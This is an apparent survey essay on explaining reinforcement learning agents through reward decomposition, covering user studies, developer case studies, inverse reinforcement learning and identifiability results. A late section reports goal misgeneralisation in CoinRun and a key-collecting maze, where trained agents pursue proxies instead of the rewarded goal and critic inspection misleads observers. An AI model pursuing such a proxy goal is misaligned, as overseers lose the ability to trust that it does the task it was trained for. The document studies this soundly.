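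Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, built a benchmark in the game Crafter that tests explanations of a policy's choices. They trained three policies with different, known goals. One seeks diamonds, another hoards items, and a third avoids attacking monsters because attacks carry a penalty. A language model reads an explanation of a policy's choice and writes five tests, each pairing a change to the game state with the action that the explanation implies. The benchmark then runs the policy on the changed states and counts the correct predictions.

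Explanations written by a language model without a structured procedure scored 0.14 on this measure, although they scored 0.99 for fluency. The strongest existing method, a dashboard of standard explanation tools, scored 0.20. Kim and colleagues reached 0.46 with a system that splits its draft into separate claims and tests the doubtful ones on the policy before answering. The same system scored 0.17 without the checks and 0.18 when the language model reviewed its own draft instead, so the gain came from querying the policy.

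The scores don't measure what share of an explanation's statements are true. Each explanation gets its own tests, so one that makes a few simple claims may get easier tests than one that describes a whole strategy. Kim and colleagues also warn that a language model can sometimes predict a model's output from general knowledge of the task. Unusual motives reduce this problem, because knowing how people normally play doesn't help much in predicting what a pacifist will do. Kim and colleagues' benchmark didn't include influence predictors. Alabdulkarim and colleagues gave their Crafter agent a motive, to dig for a diamond without making weapons or killing anything, but they trained only one such agent. A second agent on the same map, with a reward for making swords, would have shown whether the explanations changed with the motive.

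Even changing the environment can give a misleading answer to a question about a reward. Suppose the long route on the stairs map took only three moves, which would make it worth 8.1. Without the penalty for falling, but with the stairs still there, the short route would be worth only 7.2. The robot would still take the long route, because a fall would also keep it from reaching the goal. Fencing off the stairs so that the short route always succeeded would make that route worth 9, and a robot that recognised the change would switch to it. The switch could be mistaken for evidence that the robot had been avoiding the penalty, because the fence removes both the penalty and the risk of missing the goal.

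*Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a general framework for assessing explanations of AI models, describes another test, which randomises a model's learned parameters. If the explanation stays the same, it didn't depend on what the model had learned. Randomising a finished policy's parameters would leave every influence value unchanged, because the predictors are separate networks. Only the simulated paths in the explanation could change.

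A fairer version would vary the agent's rewards from the start of training. One robot could train with the stairs penalty and another without it, while the simulator recorded falls for both and trained a stairs predictor beside each. If both robots explored thoroughly, both predictors would learn an influence of 9 for short, even though the second robot never trained with the penalty. The subtraction test would expose this mistake, because it would give −1.8 for short and 6.561 for long, but the second robot would take the short route.

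## Do the explanations help users and developers?

Researchers have shown people explanations based on reward sources and asked them to describe an agent, rank its priorities or predict its next action. Those who saw the explanations usually did better than those who saw none. But the benefit varied widely by task, and some of the tests would have given the same result even if the explanations had been wrong. The evidence on developers is weaker because most of it comes from researchers examining their own agents.

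### Describing an agent and its priorities

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) studied 124 people at Oregon State University who had never taken a course in AI. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one quarter of the map on each turn. The agent gained points for damaging or destroying enemies and lost points for harm to itself or its allies. The researchers split this reward into six sources and trained a separate network for each.

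One group saw only the game and the score. A second group also saw reward bars, which chart the component values for every available action. A third saw saliency maps, which highlight the features of the game that most affect the agent's predictions, and a fourth saw both bars and maps. At the end of a two-hour session, everyone described in writing how the agent made its decisions. The researchers scored these answers mainly on four basic concepts, such as that the agent tries to maximise its score.

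People who had seen both bars and saliency maps scored significantly higher than people who had seen only the game (p = 0.005). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05. Adding only bars or only maps to the game did not significantly improve scores. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen bars scored significantly higher than people who had not (p = 0.012). The same comparison for maps was less conclusive (p = 0.086).

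The bars most clearly helped people see what the agent was trying to do. Of the 46 people who wrote that it maximised its score, 36 had seen the bars. Other differences could easily be due to chance. Nine of the 13 people who mentioned that the agent cared about future points had seen bars, and 10 of the 15 who noticed that it behaved differently when close to death had seen saliency maps. About half of all participants saw each type of explanation, so splits this uneven would occur by chance more than one time in eight.

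Eight people with no training in AI also noticed a real flaw in the agent's predictions. All eight had seen the bars, though most people who saw the bars missed the flaw. The agent expected large losses from damaging its allies even after actions that attacked enemies, but in practice it attacked allies only when it had no other option. Anderson and colleagues traced the mistake to the decomposed SARSA rule, whose values still included losses from random attacks during training.

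In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) tested whether people could identify an agent's priorities. They trained several agents with different priorities and had online participants compare the reward sources in pairs. For one driving agent, for example, participants had to decide whether speeding up or changing lanes had higher priority, or whether the two were equal. After screening, 127 participants remained in the driving study and 159 in a study with the game Ms. Pac-Man.

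Half of the groups saw reward bars. The groups also saw different moments of the agent's behaviour. Some saw a random selection, and others saw a policy summary, which picks out moments when the agent's choice makes a large difference to its expected reward. Reward bars improved accuracy in both the driving study (p < 0.02) and the Ms. Pac-Man study (p < 0.001). The policy summary helped only those people in the Ms. Pac-Man study who saw no reward bars.

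Combining reward bars with a policy summary may help when an agent's priorities are close together. One driving agent earned 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People who saw the bars with a policy summary judged its priorities correctly 55 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for people who saw the bars with random moments. Without bars, the figures were 26 per cent with the summary and 18 per cent with random moments. The margins of error for the two groups with bars overlap, so the 11-point gap between them is only weak evidence that the summary helped more than random moments did.

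The groups also differed in that people with bars saw still images, while the others saw short videos. The advantage of the bars therefore can't come from showing more of the agent's behaviour, but a still image may be easier to study than a video. Septon and colleagues suggest that their task may have favoured reward bars, since people had to compare reward sources and the bars display that comparison directly.

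### Predicting the next action

A person who understands an agent's priorities might still fail to predict its choices. In the strategy game, participants predicted each of the agent's 14 choices before seeing the explanation for it, so they had to apply what they had learned from earlier turns. No group was consistently best at predicting, and none improved over time.

On four turns, at least 75 per cent of the people who saw only the game predicted correctly, so an explanation could add little. On two others, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and no group did better than random guessing. On one of these two turns, everyone who had seen only reward bars predicted wrongly. The bars may have helped on a turn when the agent attacked an enemy fort instead of a tank that threatened an ally. Of the 19 people who predicted this, 13 had seen bars,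 but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in twelve.

On three turns, the group with both bars and maps did worst and the group with no explanation did best. On one of these turns, a participant without explanations correctly guessed that the agent would attack the weakest enemy. A participant with both bars and maps tried to combine the agent's health, the difference between friend and enemy, and the enemies' health, and guessed wrong. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups together. The explanations that produced the best descriptions of the agent could therefore make a single prediction harder.

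Alabdulkarim and colleagues found a clearer benefit on a simpler task. In MiniGrid, 81 online participants predicted whether the agent would go up or down on its way to a green square. Some coloured shapes were dangerous, but participants weren't told which ones. In the first round, the researchers decided which shape was dangerous after each person had answered, so that everybody guessed wrong. That shape stayed dangerous for the next two rounds, which counted towards the result.

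After each prediction, everyone saw the agent's actual route. One group saw nothing else. The others received an experiential explanation, the average Q-values of the two routes, or a heatmap of the agent's highest value in each square. The percentages in the paper correspond to these numbers of people:

| Explanation | Both predictions correct | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Experiential | 18 of 21 | 85.7% |
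| Average Q-values | 14 of 21 | 66.7% |
| Heatmap | 12 of 19 | 63.2% |
| None | 11 of 20 | 55.0% |

Only the difference between experiential explanations and no explanation was significant. If one more person in the experiential group had made a mistake, a standard test would give a p-value of about 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The published statistics also appear to contain an error. Alabdulkarim and colleagues report a chi-squared value of 4.404 with three degrees of freedom, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.22. With one degree of freedom, the usual number for comparing two groups, the p-value would be 0.036, which agrees with their conclusion.

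The 2025 journal version includes a second study, set in Crafter, with 96 new participants. The researchers replaced the game's pictures so that knowledge of Minecraft would not help. Trees looked like rocks, for instance, and zombies looked like ducks. Each person first guessed which of two options the agent would choose. They then saw the answer, with or without an explanation, and made a prediction about a later decision. The groups appear to have had 32 people each:

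| Explanation | Correct before any explanation | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Experiential | 13 of 32 | 23 of 32 |
| Agent's value for each option | 9 of 32 | 9 of 32 |
| None | 12 of 32 | 11 of 32 |

This result is much less likely to be due to chance, since the reported test corresponds to a p-value of about 0.001. People who saw experiential explanations were also better at ranking the reward sources by importance to the agent. Their average squared error was 1.19, compared with 3.09 for people who saw the agent's values and 3.63 for people who saw no explanation.

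Both studies tested more people than situations. All participants in the MiniGrid study saw the same three maps, and the Crafter study used four decisions by one trained agent, with each participant starting from one of them. The results are therefore better evidence of how other people would respond to these explanations than of how well the method would explain another agent.

### What a correct answer proves

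In MiniGrid, once people know which shape is dangerous, they can easily predict that the agent will take the route that avoids it. The experiential explanation identified the shape, in phrases such as "dangerous blue obstacles", but the heatmap and Q-values shown to the comparison groups did not. The designer had supplied the description of the danger as part of the reward function. Telling people that blue shapes are dangerous might have worked just as well, without any influence predictors, but the study had no group that was told only this.

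The Crafter study has a similar gap. The experiential explanation listed the agent's next priorities, while the main alternative gave two numbers from which no one could infer those priorities. A stronger comparison would have shown another group the agent's component values as reward bars. Alabdulkarim and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations also differed in form, with sentences compared against numbers and pictures.

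A more serious problem is that, in Crafter, the researchers marked answers against the same influence values that the explanations used. The correct prediction was the option tied to the source with the highest influence value, and the ordering task also asked about the influences. If a predictor had been wrong about the agent, participants who believed it would still have received full marks, and those who recognized the error would have lost marks. The study is good evidence that people can understand and apply the explanations, but it doesn't test whether the explanations are true.

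The Ms. Pac-Man study had a milder form of this problem. Its researchers determined each agent's true priorities by watching it play and looking at its Q-values, and the bars showed parts of those same Q-values. They had also trained the agents with HRA, which calculates each source's value as if the agent's future actions will be the best ones for that source alone. An HRA agent chooses its actions by adding up these values, so the bars can still show what it prioritises, but they may not match the rewards it goes on to collect.

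In the driving study, the researchers took the correct answers from the rewards they had set. This makes the answers independent of the bars, but an agent's choices don't always follow the sizes of its rewards. The researchers noted this in Ms. Pac-Man, where an agent with no special weighting concentrated on ordinary pills, which are worth the least individually but fill the maze.

The studies using MiniGrid and the strategy game compared people's predictions with what the agent did. However, a false explanation could still lead to correct predictions. Suppose a robot avoids stairs only because it is penalized for the noise it makes when it falls on them, not for the fall itself. A user told that the robot avoids falls would predict its route correctly in every building with hard stairs. The mistake would show only in a building with carpeted stairs, where a fall makes no noise. Tests of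 prediction need cases like this, in which the true explanation and a plausible false one lead to different predictions.

People's ratings of the explanations are even weaker evidence that the explanations are true. In MiniGrid, participants rated experiential explanations highest on every question except trust. For understandability, experiential explanations averaged 4.38 on a five-point scale, against 3.28 for Q-values and 3.00 for heatmaps. Alabdulkarim and colleagues report that experiential explanations also had the best averages in Crafter on everything but trust, though only the difference in sufficient detail was significant. But the averages printed for sufficient detail contradict that ranking, with 3.33 for experiential explanations and 4.06 for the agent's values.

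Ratings also did not match performance in the studies by Septon and colleagues. Reward bars made people more accurate without clearly increasing their confidence or satisfaction. For driving, the groups' ratings did not differ, so someone relying on a satisfaction survey would have concluded that the bars were useless.

The lower ranking for trust isn't necessarily a failure, because a good explanation should reduce a user's trust in an agent that is about to make a mistake. To measure this, a study would have to include both reliable and unreliable agents and ask people when they would take over. These studies asked people to describe, rank, predict and rate, but not to decide when to take over.

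Some participants in Crafter also wanted information that the explanations didn't give. One answered every question about the agent's next decision correctly but complained of not knowing the agent's goal, so its motivation made no sense to them. The explanation covered only the agent's action and the few steps after it, and could leave out the diamond that the agent was ultimately seeking.

### Why shaping dominated the lander's choices

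The case studies for developers concern a different kind of user, one who can change the reward or the training. Juozapaitis and colleagues, who designed their tools mainly for developers, found that shaping rewards dominated the lunar lander's choices. Shaping rewards can't do this if they are exactly potential-based and the learned values are accurate.

The rules of the simulator suggest why the shaping doesn't cancel. Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander*, the official documentation, describes rewards that rise as the craft gets closer to the pad and slows down, and fall as it moves away or speeds up. According to the version history, the agent gains 10 points when a leg touches the ground and loses 10 if the leg lifts off again. A simulator that gives each state a score Φ and pays the agent the change in score would produce this pattern. That reward is close to the exact form, but it leaves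 out the discount factor γ:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in square brackets is the exact form, which cancels along a route. The remainder gives the agent a small fraction of the new state's score on every move, so an action that reaches a good state sooner receives more reward. The exact form would require the agent's discount factor, but the simulator's documented settings, such as gravity and wind, don't include one.

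A further difference arises at the end of the episode, because exact cancellation requires a score of zero in the final state. The agent would therefore have to lose the points for its legs when it finished. The documentation describes no such deduction, so a craft that lands on both legs apparently keeps 20 points that a craft falling on its side never receives. The leg reward also encourages the agent to land sooner. With γ = 0.99, the 20 points count as 18.1 if both legs touch down after ten further moves and as 12.1 after fifty. The gap of 6 points equals the fuel penalty for 20 frames of main-engine use.

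The landing bonus of 100 has less effect than its size suggests because it comes long after touchdown. A bonus 100 moves away counts as only 37, while a reward for slowing down arrives with the next move.

So the shaping can affect the agent's choices, as the explanations indicated, but the rules don't show how strongly it should. Juozapaitis and colleagues compared learned values with exact ones only in Cliffworld, so errors in the lander's values may have exaggerated the effect. Dominant shaping also doesn't mean that the agent neglects its real task, because a safe landing requires being slow and close to the pad too. A developer who wanted to know whether the crash penalty and landing bonus were still necessary would have to train an agent without them.

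The positive values for penalties that the same researchers traced to the Adam optimiser are perhaps the strongest example of how separate values help developers. A positive total is normal, because the agent can also earn rewards, but a positive value for a source that only takes points away must be an error. A developer can check for such errors automatically, without knowing the correct values.

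In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan and colleagues tried to correct a smaller error of this kind, in which the predicted value of the crash penalty was sometimes positive. Forcing it to stay negative made the predictions easier to interpret. The agents landed no better, though, so fixing an incorrect component value doesn't always improve behaviour.

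Whether a developer can use this check depends on how the reward is split. Farama Foundation's *MO-Lunar-Lander* is a version of the simulator that returns four separate rewards, so the developer doesn't have to change the code. However, it puts the crash penalty and the landing bonus in the same source, so a positive value for that source could be correct. A value near zero could mean that the agent expects neither event soon, or that it considers them equally likely. It also combines the four shaping rewards into one, so a developer couldn't separate the effect of speed from that of distance.

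### A missing input and a walker that stood still

Predicting each reward source separately also helped MacGlashan and colleagues find that the lander agent was missing an input, the time since the craft had stopped moving. Without it, the agent's forecast of the landing bonus went flat. The agent had already learned to land, so adding the input corrected the forecast but didn't improve how it flew.

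MacGlashan and colleagues also tracked the influence of each source during training, averaged over ten runs. The crash penalty had a large influence at first and a smaller one later, which suggests that the agents learned early to avoid crashing. The landing bonus had little influence at the start. Some other sources never had much influence, and the researchers suggest that these might be unnecessary or need more attention. A developer can't determine which from the influence metric, because a source with little influence on current choices may still have affected what the agent learned.

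The explanations helped most clearly with a two-legged robot on an obstacle course. The robot received a reward for moving forward and a penalty for falling. An untrained robot falls often and hardly walks, so it learned about the penalty long before it learned about the reward. Early in training, the fall penalty had much more influence than the forward reward, and the robot predicted almost no reward for moving forward. It often stood still, which avoided falls but kept it from learning to walk.

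The researchers responded by reducing the weight of the fall penalty to 0.01 and gradually raising it to 1 during training. This made falls matter less early on and restored the original reward by the end. Over ten trials, robots trained with the changing weight moved significantly further forward in the first 200,000 training steps than robots trained with a constant weight. The standard method also produced good walkers eventually, so the benefit was faster learning.

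Of these diagnoses, the one for the walking robot has the best support, because the researchers compared its remedy with ordinary training under the same conditions. The explanation for the lander's flat predictions also has direct support, because adding the missing input improved them. The claim that the lander relied too much on shaping is still only an interpretation of its learned values.

MacGlashan and colleagues also used the influence metric to make a more tentative diagnosis from a single run of a trained walker. The forward reward dominated for most of the run. The fall penalty dominated when the robot was in danger of falling into a pit, until it regained its balance, and again when it got stuck at an obstacle. The researchers suggest that if the obstacle was passable, the robot may have needed more exploration. The metric can't confirm this, but a developer could test it in another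 training run.

Even the controlled comparison tests only whether the fix worked, not whether the component values helped anyone find it. A developer who watched the robot stand still might have guessed that it was avoiding falls and reduced the penalty without looking at those values. To measure how much the values help, researchers could give two groups of developers the same faulty agents, show the values to only one group, and compare how many faults each group repaired and how long it took. The case studies can't provide this measurement, because the people who found the faults had also built the tools and chosen the examples.

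## Can reward sources be recovered from a finished policy?

The developers in these case studies split their rewards before training, but someone who inherits a finished agent may have only a policy trained on a single total reward. Alabdulkarim and colleagues argue that an agent discards the qualitative features of its training, so its experiences cannot be recovered afterward. How far this is true depends on what the investigator still has besides the policy.

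### The simulator and the reward code

A component value depends on the policy, the environment and the rule that sets the reward from one source, but not on how the policy came about. An investigator who has the policy, a simulator and the code that computes the reward can therefore find the component values long after training.

To estimate the value of short at S, the investigator can use the same forced runs that test a prediction and have the reward code record each reward by source. Reducing the typical error in the stairs figure to 0.1 takes about 1,300 runs. These are quick in a simulator, but a real robot would fall about 260 times.

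For a larger problem, the investigator can freeze the policy and train one network per source, using the frozen policy's action as the next action in every update. In some ways this is easier than training the networks alongside the policy, because the policy no longer changes. The investigator can also start runs where data are scarce, such as next to a danger that a competent agent avoids. The investigator could also train influence predictors afterwards, but their updates assume the best action for each source, so they would need experience of many actions that the policy never takes.

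The claim that training discards this information is therefore too strong when the simulator and the reward code are still available. An investigator can use them to recover the agent's expected reward from each source and removal influence, which uses the same values, but not the history of the training run. In the earlier example of the long route full of dead ends, the finished robot's component values would not show that the bonus had helped it find the goal. The investigator could train new robots without the bonus and see whether they find the route. That would measure what the bonus usually does under this training procedure, but not whether it helped the first robot, which might have found the goal by luck.

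### A log of the training run

A log can recover part of the agent's history. Influence predictors learn only from stored records of the agent's moves, each with the states before and after it and the reward it earned, so replaying a complete log in the original order would train the same kind of predictor, even years later.

The log has to contain every input the reward code uses. If the penalty for a hard landing depends on the force of impact and the log holds only camera images, the investigator can't recompute the penalty. A log of total rewards is enough on the original stairs map, where +10 can only come from the goal and −10 can only come from the stairs. If a fall also carries a noise penalty, the log shows −20 and the investigator needs the code to split it between the two penalties.

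Some logs keep only one total per episode. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* covers an ideal version of this case, in which the observer knows the exact discounted total of every possible run from the starting states. Even then, the reward for individual moves can differ by a potential-based shaping reward whose potential is zero in the starting states, and it can take any value for moves that no run can reach. On the stairs map, for example, adding 5.4 for arriving at A and subtracting 6 on the next move leaves the totals unchanged, because the two cancel after discounting.

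With a full log, the investigator can see when the robot first reached the goal by the long route and how many bonuses it had collected by then. If the log includes copies of the policy from different stages of training, the investigator can compute component values for each copy and track how they changed. This is good evidence about what the robot experienced, but it doesn't show what the robot would have learned from different experiences.

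### Behaviour without the reward

Now suppose that the reward code is lost. An observer knows the map, the odds of slipping and the discount factor, and can watch the robot for as long as necessary. The observer even knows that the goal pays 10 and that only the stairs carry any other reward. The size of the stairs penalty, p, is unknown. Then

Q(S, short) = 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × p) = 7.2 − 0.18p

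Long is worth 6.561 whatever p is, so the robot takes it whenever p is above 3.55.

| Stairs penalty | Value of short | Choice at S | Stairs' contribution in favour of long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.66 | short | 0.54 |
| 4 | 6.48 | long | 0.72 |
| 10 | 5.4 | long | 1.8 |
| 100 | −10.8 | long | 18 |

At A, forward is better than sideways for every penalty in the table. Robots trained with penalties of 4, 10 and 100 therefore have identical policies, and an observer cannot tell them apart by their behaviour. The goal contributes −0.639 in every row, so the stairs' contribution may barely outweigh the goal's or be 28 times as large. If the goal's reward is also unknown, the behaviour shows only that the penalty is more than 0.355 times that reward.

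Recovering the exact reward would still not recover its sources. If the designer relabels the penalty of 10 as 6 for injury and 4 for noise, both applied at every fall, the robot receives the same total on every move and learns the same policy. But removing the single penalty reversed the choice at S, whereas removing either injury or noise leaves a penalty above 3.55, so the robot still goes long and neither source appears decisive.

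### How many rewards fit one policy

Inferring a reward from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell (2000) described all the rewards that fit a given policy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and found that the set is usually large. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their result for a finite number of states, known transition probabilities and a reward R that depends only on the state. Write a₁ for the action the policy takes in each state. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every state i and every other action a,

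(P_a₁(i) − P_a(i)) (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

Here P_a(i) lists the probabilities of the next state after action a in state i, P_a₁ is the table of these probabilities for the policy's own actions, and I is the identity matrix. The last two factors, (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R, give the value of every state under the policy. The condition therefore requires that, in every state, the average value of the next state be at least as high under the policy's action as under any other action. If the inequality is strict everywhere, no other policy is optimal.

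A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies the condition, because it makes every policy optimal. Komanduru and Honorio show that if any reward makes the policy strictly optimal, infinitely many do, even if rewards that differ only in scale are counted as the same. The stairs map is an example.

An algorithm that returns a single reward needs a further rule for choosing it. Ng and Russell favour rewards that clearly separate the observed policy from worse ones, but they penalise large rewards and limit their size. Komanduru and Honorio minimise the sum of absolute rewards, while requiring every chosen action to beat the alternatives by at least 1. Suppose only the goal and the stairs may carry a reward and the limit is 10. With a light penalty on size, the first rule gives +10 for the goal and −10 for the stairs. These match the true values only because the designer happened to set both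 at the limit. The second rule gives 0 for the goal and −5.56 for the stairs. Both results fit the robot's behaviour perfectly, but an explanation based on the second would leave out the goal.

Other researchers describe the whole set of rewards that fit a policy. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the form of this set for tasks of fixed length. Each state can have any value at each step, and these values determine the rewards for the actions the expert takes. The reward for an action the expert never takes can be any amount below the level that would make it as good as the expert's action. For short at S, that amount is long's lead over short, which is 1.161 with the true penalty and 17.361 with a penalty of 100. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) also works with a set of rewards, and removes differences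 of scale by requiring the rewards to be non-negative and add up to one.

### What an agent's randomness reveals

If a policy always takes the best action, an observer can tell which action is better but not by how much. The observer may be able to recover the size of the difference if the policy sometimes takes the worse action. For example, the robot that chose at S with probabilities proportional to e^Q went long 76 per cent of the time. The logarithm of the odds of going long is 1.161, which is how much higher Q is for long than for the other action. An observer who knew the goal's reward, and knew that the only other reward was on the stairs, could solve 0.18p − 0.639 = 1.161 to find the stairs penalty, p = 10.

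The result depends on the observer's knowledge of where rewards can occur. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, drop that assumption. They consider agents that maximise reward plus an entropy bonus with weight λ, in an endless task with finitely many states and actions. The observer knows λ, the discount factor, the transition probabilities T and the exact policy. Cao and colleagues prove that one can pick any number v(s) for each state, and there will be exactly one reward function that produces the policy and has these numbers as its state values:

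f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. With n states, n numbers therefore remain free however long the observer watches.

If we set them all to zero and λ = 1, a robot that goes long 76 per cent of the time would receive −0.27 for choosing long and −1.43 for choosing short. These rewards explain the choice completely without reference to what happens later, so the danger at A has no part in the explanation. Cao and colleagues note that many methods of inverse reinforcement learning tacitly assume this kind of short-sighted agent.

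*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* compares several kinds of evidence. It assumes finitely many states, unlimited data, and known transition probabilities and discount factor. The reward may depend on the state, the action and the next state.

| What the observer knows | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| The Q-values | How the reward is spread over the possible outcomes of an action |
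| The action probabilities of an entropy-regularised agent | The same, plus potential-based shaping |
| All the best actions in every state | Every change that leaves the same actions best |

If the observer sees only the agent's runs and not its full policy, the rewards in states the agent never reaches are also undetermined, or nearly so.

Even the Q-values, the most informative evidence in the table, may not show whether slipping onto the stairs is penalized or rewarded. Going forward at A has an expected reward of 6, but a reward of 0 for reaching the goal and +30 for slipping would give the same average. This ambiguity arises only if the reward for landing on the stairs can depend on the action that led there. If it must be the same for every action, the −10 for going sideways shows that slipping is penalized.

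The ambiguity is harmless when the goal is a good policy for the same map, since any reward that makes the same actions best will do. But an explanation needs the actual reward amounts, and so does a prediction for a different map. If the chance of slipping falls to one in ten, moving forward has an expected reward of 8 under the original reward but 3 under the one that assigns 30 to slipping. The same work proves that rewards with identical Q-values in one environment can differ by any amount for an action whose transition probabilities change.

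### Watching in more than one environment

Changing the environment can also help, if the agent adapts to the change. Suppose the designer trained a second robot on the stairs map with the same rewards but a discount factor of 0.8. For this robot, long is worth 4.096 and short is worth 4.8, so it goes short. It would go short only if the penalty were below 14.4. Together, the two robots' choices imply that the penalty lies between 3.55 and 14.4.

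Cao and colleagues prove that two entropy-regularised agents can determine the reward much more precisely. The agents must face the same reward but have different discount factors or transition probabilities. Using a tilde for the second agent's problem, consider the equation

w(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′|s, a) w̃(s′)

The pair is "value-distinguishing" if, in every solution that holds for all states and actions, at least one of w and w̃ has the same value in every state. In that case, either no reward fits both policies or the reward is determined up to an added constant. The constant must apply in every state forever. On the stairs map, where episodes end, a constant added only until the episode ends could change the robot's route.

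Whether a pair meets this condition depends on how much the actions differ in their effects. The stairs map offers too few choices, with eight states, counting the goal and the stairs, and only ten combinations of state and action. That gives ten equations for sixteen unknowns, so a second discount factor can't determine a reward that may take any value anywhere. Cao and colleagues add that even when the condition holds, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward if the equations are nearly dependent.

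For a task of fixed length, one agent can be enough to identify the reward, because the way its policy changes with the time left takes the place of a second environment. Cao and colleagues prove that a reward that does not change over time, if one exists, is unique up to a constant when the observer knows the reward for the final state and how the entropy-regularised policy varies with the time left. The proof also requires that the agent can occupy any state at the last decision, and that different sequences of actions divide its time among the states in sufficiently different ways.

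These results are hard to apply to one finished policy, because they require an agent that is optimal in each setting. A robot with a fixed table of actions doesn't change its route when the chance of slipping changes. If that chance fell to 5 per cent, the short route would be worth 8.1, but the robot would still take the long one. An observer who assumed this choice was optimal would conclude the stairs penalty was above 44. If the robot replanned for each map, the observer could lower the chance of slipping step by step and see the robot switch to the short route at 13.55 per cent, which corresponds to a penalty of 10.

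### The agent that ran past the coin

The theorems assume that the agent acts well for the reward it was given. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that stop doing so outside training. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

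Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but appears to pursue something other than the reward it was trained on. When they put the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the problem became much less common.

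*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result and found that agents trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20 per cent of the level went on to find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) kept the original training levels and let an agent using an algorithm called ACE continue learning on levels with moved coins, without reward information from those levels. The agent learned to go for the coin. Both remedies gave agents experience of levels where the coin was not at the end.

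Component values from the training levels can't reveal the fault. A policy that goes to the coin and one that goes to the right-hand end make the same moves on every training level and collect the same coin. Their component values are therefore identical, since these depend only on the policy's behaviour, the environment and the reward. With the discount factor of 0.999 that Langosco and colleagues used, a coin reached on the hundredth move is worth 9.06 under either policy. Attributing all of this value to the coin is correct, because the coin is the source of the reward, but it doesn't show whether the policy responds to the coin or to the position where the coin has always been.

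Leaving out a source doesn't help either. The coin is the only source of reward, so without it all values are zero, and an agent trained without it would learn nothing about the task. Both tests would correctly show that the coin's reward mattered during training, but they would be misleading about what the agent will do next.

The two policies behave differently on a level where the coin sits on a ledge away from the main route. If the first policy reaches the coin on the twentieth move, the coin adds 9.81 to that policy's value and nothing to the value of a policy that runs past it. An investigator has to get these figures from new runs on such levels, because a network that learned component values only on the original levels could make the same mistake as the agent and predict a coin at the end of every level.

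A maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows that an agent can pursue objects that are not a source of its reward. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Reward bars from training would have shown chests as the only source and would not have indicated this behavior.

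Langosco and colleagues compare the problem to inverse reinforcement learning. In both, two different rewards can fit everything that happened in the available environments but disagree elsewhere. In inverse reinforcement learning, the observer lacks the evidence to choose between them. In CoinRun, the designer knew the reward exactly, but the training levels didn't distinguish it from a reward for reaching the end of each level.

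The paper also defines a way to infer the agent's apparent goal from its behaviour. For each reward in a list of candidates, the method calculates how probable the observed path would be for an agent pursuing that reward. It then compares these goal-seeking agents with fixed rules that have no goal. Langosco and colleagues tested this on paths they had constructed in a 20 × 20 grid, where each accessible square was a possible goal. The method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old position was goal-directed, and 0.067 for a path that imitated an agent lost in unfamiliar territory. The method needs a suitable list of candidates, and Langosco and colleagues say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

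### Looking inside the network

An investigator who has the agent's networks may be able to learn more than its actions show. If the developer kept the critic, the critic's values can narrow down the size of a penalty. With a goal reward of 10, an accurate critic would value A at 6 if the stairs penalty were 10 and at 7.2 if it were 4, even though both penalties produce the same policy. However, an actor-critic agent doesn't need its critic after training, so a released policy may not include one.

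The critic may also have learned something different from the actor. In CoinRun, the coin is the only source of reward, so the critic's output estimates the coin's component value. Langosco and colleagues fed the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. Its values were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference.

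They then replaced the wall at the end with one the agent could pass through. The critic gave its highest values just in front of the wall. If the actor had learned the same thing, the agent would have stopped there or come back. Instead, in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it ran through and kept going right. Someone who inspected only the critic would have concluded that the agent was heading for the wall.

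Langosco and colleagues also mapped the pixels that most affected the critic's output. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin. But the researchers found it hard to tell whether a highlighted object raised or lowered the value, since dangerous buzzsaws sometimes appeared to raise it. They also couldn't rule out that the coin still had some importance. The maps suggested that the wall was worth testing, and the permeable wall was a much clearer test of what the actor had learned.

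A feature found inside a policy network may not affect the agent's actions. For example, the network may contain an accurate signal for the coin's position without using it to choose moves. To test whether the network uses the signal, an investigator would have to alter it and see whether the agent's actions change. A change would show that the policy responds to the coin, but not how much reward the agent received for the coin in training.

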